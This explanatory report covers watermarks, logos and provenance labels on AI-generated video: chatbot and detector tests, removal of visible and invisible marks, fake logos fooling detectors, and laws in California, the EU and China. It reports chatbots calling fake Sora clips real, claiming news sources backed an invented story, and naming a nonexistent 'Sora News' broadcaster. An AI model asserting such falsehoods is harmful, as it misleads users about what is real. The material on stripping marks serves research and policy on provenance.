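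Farid had also predicted that someone would release a model without safeguards like OpenAI's, and on watermarks he was right. By mid-2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was offering its overseas video service Seedance 2.0 without a watermark by default, according to the Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026).

Ben Colman of Reality Defender and Andy Parsons of Adobe have both said that C2PA is not enough on its own. Colman's company sells deepfake detection software and would gain if platforms bought more of it. Parsons's agreement carries more weight because Adobe is one of C2PA's main backers.

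### What a visible logo achieves

People often ask chatbots whether a video is real. In *AI Fools Itself*, NewsGuard analysts Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) measured how much the Sora logo helped chatbots answer. They made 20 Sora videos of false news claims and erased the logo from a copy of each. They then uploaded both versions to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". This produced 40 answers per chatbot with the logo and 40 without. They counted an answer as a failure if the chatbot called the video real, denied that AI had made it or declined to answer.

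| Chatbot | Failure rate without the logo | Failure rate with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

When the logo was present, the chatbots usually cited it as evidence, and it also seemed to make them search more thoroughly for fact-checks. Without it, ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources supported an invented story about an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old.

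NewsGuard's analysts used the same clips with and without the logo, so the test shows the logo's effect. It doesn't show how well chatbots tell real videos from fake ones, because all the videos were AI-made and a chatbot that called every video fake would have had a perfect score.

A logo helps only if the viewer knows what it means. Grok described one clip with a visible logo as a segment from "Sora News", a broadcaster that does not exist. Many people also seemed to believe the fake pepper-spray clips despite the logo. Rubinson and Chomnalez did not count these people or compare the clips with copies without the logo, so it is unclear how often the logo fails.

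### Detectors also relied on the logo

When a clip has no mark, platforms can use a detector, software that judges from the content whether a video is AI-made. But some detectors may have partly learned to look for the visible watermark. Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested this in *RobustSora* with 3,000 real videos and 3,500 from five AI generators. They trained detectors on real videos and watermarked AI videos, then removed the watermarks from other AI videos and checked how many the detectors still caught.

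All ten detectors caught a smaller share of the clips, with drops of 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. In a comparison of generators using four of the detectors, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on Sora 2 clips, but only by about 3 to 6 points on clips from Pika and Open-Sora 2. The researchers attributed the difference to Sora's prominent logo. The Pika and Open-Sora 2 clips had weaker watermarks or none.

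Erasing a logo leaves traces of editing, which could confuse even a detector that had never learned the logo. To check this, the team repainted a patch of the same size elsewhere in the picture and left the logo in place. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 2.0 points across the six detectors in this check, so most of the larger drop after erasing the logo came from losing the logo itself.

Wang and colleagues also put false Sora logos on real videos. The share of these videos recognised as real fell by 6.4 to 9.0 percentage points for eight of the ten detectors, while the other two showed no statistically significant change. The detector with the best overall accuracy recognised 78 percent of the real videos with the false logos, down from 86 percent without them. When the team added examples of erased and false logos to the training data of the two strongest detectors, each recovered 3 to 4 points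 on both tests.

In the original training data, watermarks appeared only on AI videos, so the detectors could easily learn to identify those videos by the watermark. Commercial detectors trained on other videos may rely on it less.

These were laboratory tests. People outside the laboratory could also add false Sora logos, but nobody appears to have documented a case in which one discredited a real video. However, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns that people use the results of AI detection to dismiss authentic content, citing reporting from Iran.

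### What a missing mark tells a viewer

A viewer can learn more from a missing mark when more AI clips keep theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of every 1,000 clips on a platform are AI-made, the other 800 are real, and nobody puts false marks on real clips.

| Share of AI clips that keep a readable mark | Unmarked AI clips | All unmarked clips | Probability that an unmarked clip is AI-made |
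|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 11% |
| None | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

If no marks survive, the viewer learns nothing by checking for one, and the probability stays at 20 percent. If 90 percent survive, a missing mark is good evidence that a clip is real, as long as the viewer knows nothing else about it.

But people who want to deceive are more likely to remove the mark. Suppose careless users made 180 of the 200 AI clips and left the marks on, while determined users made the other 20 and removed every mark. The survival rate is still 90 percent, and the probability that an unmarked clip is AI-made is still 2.4 percent, but now every unmarked AI clip is a deliberate fake. Widespread marking would then give viewers a good reason to trust unmarked videos, which would make the remaining fakes more believable. A missing mark should therefore not reassure viewers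 who already have a reason to suspect a clip.

Marks can be more useful for counting AI clips than for judging a single one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) compares this use of watermarks to wastewater testing, which tracks a disease through a community without testing each person. In the example where half the marks survive, a platform would find marks on 100 of its 1,000 clips. If it knew the survival rate, it could correctly estimate that 200 were AI-made. But the estimate would leave out clips from AI models that add no mark, and the survival rate might be hard to work out.

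### How durable invisible watermarks are

An invisible watermark can include an identification number for the clip's C2PA record. If a platform strips the record from the file, a checker can use the number to find a copy in a database.

Young and colleagues examined how much this helps by combining C2PA metadata and an invisible watermark with a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the content to find similar files. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker could get after various errors and attacks. In 20 of these, the checker could be highly confident that the file was the one the company had signed and that nobody had changed the record. In all 20, either the file still had a valid C2PA record, or the watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file.

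If someone erases the logo or a platform compresses the video, the watermark may survive and lead to the stored record, but the hash will no longer match. The watermark is then evidence of where the clip came from, but it can't confirm that the clip is the original version. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker evidence to forensic investigators. Under that policy, if a Sora clip had lost its logo and been posted to TikTok, its watermark would have helped an investigator but not an ordinary viewer. OpenAI's public checker for images is less strict and reports a SynthID watermark even if the metadata is gone.

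Microsoft's researchers are cautious about watermarks because even a genuine one can mislead people. If someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, the tool may watermark the result. A checker that reads only the watermark could then make the whole photograph look AI-made. The researchers suggest showing viewers which part of the picture changed.

An invisible watermark can survive the removal of a visible one. Chomnalez and Marchl removed the visible watermark from five images made with Google's AI, and Gemini still identified all five as AI-made. It probably detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google designed to withstand such edits. The sample is small, but the result suggests that someone who erases only the visible watermark would often leave the invisible one behind.

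Young and colleagues write that "sophisticated actors" can remove even the best invisible watermarks. They cite research in which people removed invisible watermarks from images and audio almost perfectly, with little loss of quality. They also expect state-backed attackers to be able to defeat metadata, watermarks and fingerprints.

The evidence for video is similar. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study, VideoMarkBench, in which every video watermark tested failed completely against attackers with full access to the watermarking system. Attackers with less access could also succeed in some conditions, and ordinary compression could make a watermark harder to read.

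### Signing real footage instead

Another approach is to mark real footage, whose makers want to keep the marks. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author of the Microsoft study, led a team that developed an early method for certifying authentic media, which later grew into C2PA. He and his co-authors write that a priority "must be certifying reality itself".

Signing real footage would also make missing metadata more informative. Susser and colleagues point out that missing metadata can raise suspicion only if real videos normally have it.

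The main objection is that people would then distrust genuine footage from anyone who could not sign it. Young and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give the example of people who film human rights abuses without access to the right tools. A camera's signature is also only as trustworthy as the camera's security, and a Nikon camera has already signed an AI image. The study concludes that ordinary offline cameras cannot support high-confidence results and need secure hardware to protect their signing keys. Until most people own suitable cameras, unsigned footage will remain normal, and viewers will have little reason to treat it as suspicious.

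### What the law requires

AI companies have little commercial reason to mark their output, because marks may discourage people from using their products. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for governments to intervene. But its review of 49 policy documents from the United States and the EU found gaps between what policymakers wanted and what the technology could do.

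California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), these companies must put a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and audio, offer users a visible one and provide a free public detection tool. The hidden mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, according to the California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025), which amended the law. Young and colleagues argue that no current method can meet that standard against a skilled attacker.

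From 1 January 2027, California will also require platforms with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data, show users the information it contains about a file's origin and, where technically feasible, avoid knowingly stripping it. The duties cover only data that follows widely adopted standards, according to the copy of the latest amendment in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). If platforms comply, a clip like the one The Washington Post uploaded should keep its provenance data or at least have a label.

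On the same date, websites that host AI models for download must stop knowingly offering models that do not add the required marks. This partly answers Farid's concern, but people could still get such models from sites outside California's jurisdiction. Camera makers must offer marks on new camera models from 2028. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for AI companies, large platforms and camera makers.

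The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark their output in a form that software can read and detect, according to the European Commission. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says this duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to existing ones since 2 December. OpenAI closed Sora's API in September, before the deadline for existing systems.

The EU also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, but it exempts personal use. Another law firm's guide, Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), describes a voluntary code under which AI companies combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark and offer a free checking tool. The marking rules do not require social media platforms to check uploads.

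Neither California nor the EU bans removal tools in these rules. An earlier version of California's AB 853 would have barred hosting platforms from offering tools designed to remove the marks, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Legislative Scoring Report* (2025), but the legislature left this out of the final law. Orrick reports that the European Commission's guidelines require a mark when AI removes objects from a video. An AI tool that erases a logo might therefore have to mark its own output, though Orrick does not discuss that case.

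China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, a month before Sora 2 came out, go further. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require AI services to put hidden labels in a file's metadata and visible ones on content that could mislead the public. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads and label AI content. Even if the metadata has no label, they must add a warning when the user declares the content AI-made or when they detect signs of AI. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, fake or hide the labels, or to provide tools or services for doing so.

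The rules allow a service to provide content without a visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the service keeps records for at least six months. One ByteDance service offers this option to paying users, much as OpenAI did with Sora's Pro plan.

OCPL found that after nearly ten months of these rules, removal tools were still widely available and many unlabelled AI videos were circulating, even though regulators had acted against removal services. In one two-month campaign, regulators reported clearing 960,000 pieces of problematic content, not all of it AI-made, but people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. OCPL gives no figures for removal before and after the ban, so we can't rule out that the ban deterred some people.

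Chinese platforms also wrongly labelled human work as AI-made, and some digital artists began livestreaming their work to prove they had made it themselves. According to OCPL, such mistakes can lead people to look for ways to avoid the labels, which adds to the demand for removal tools.
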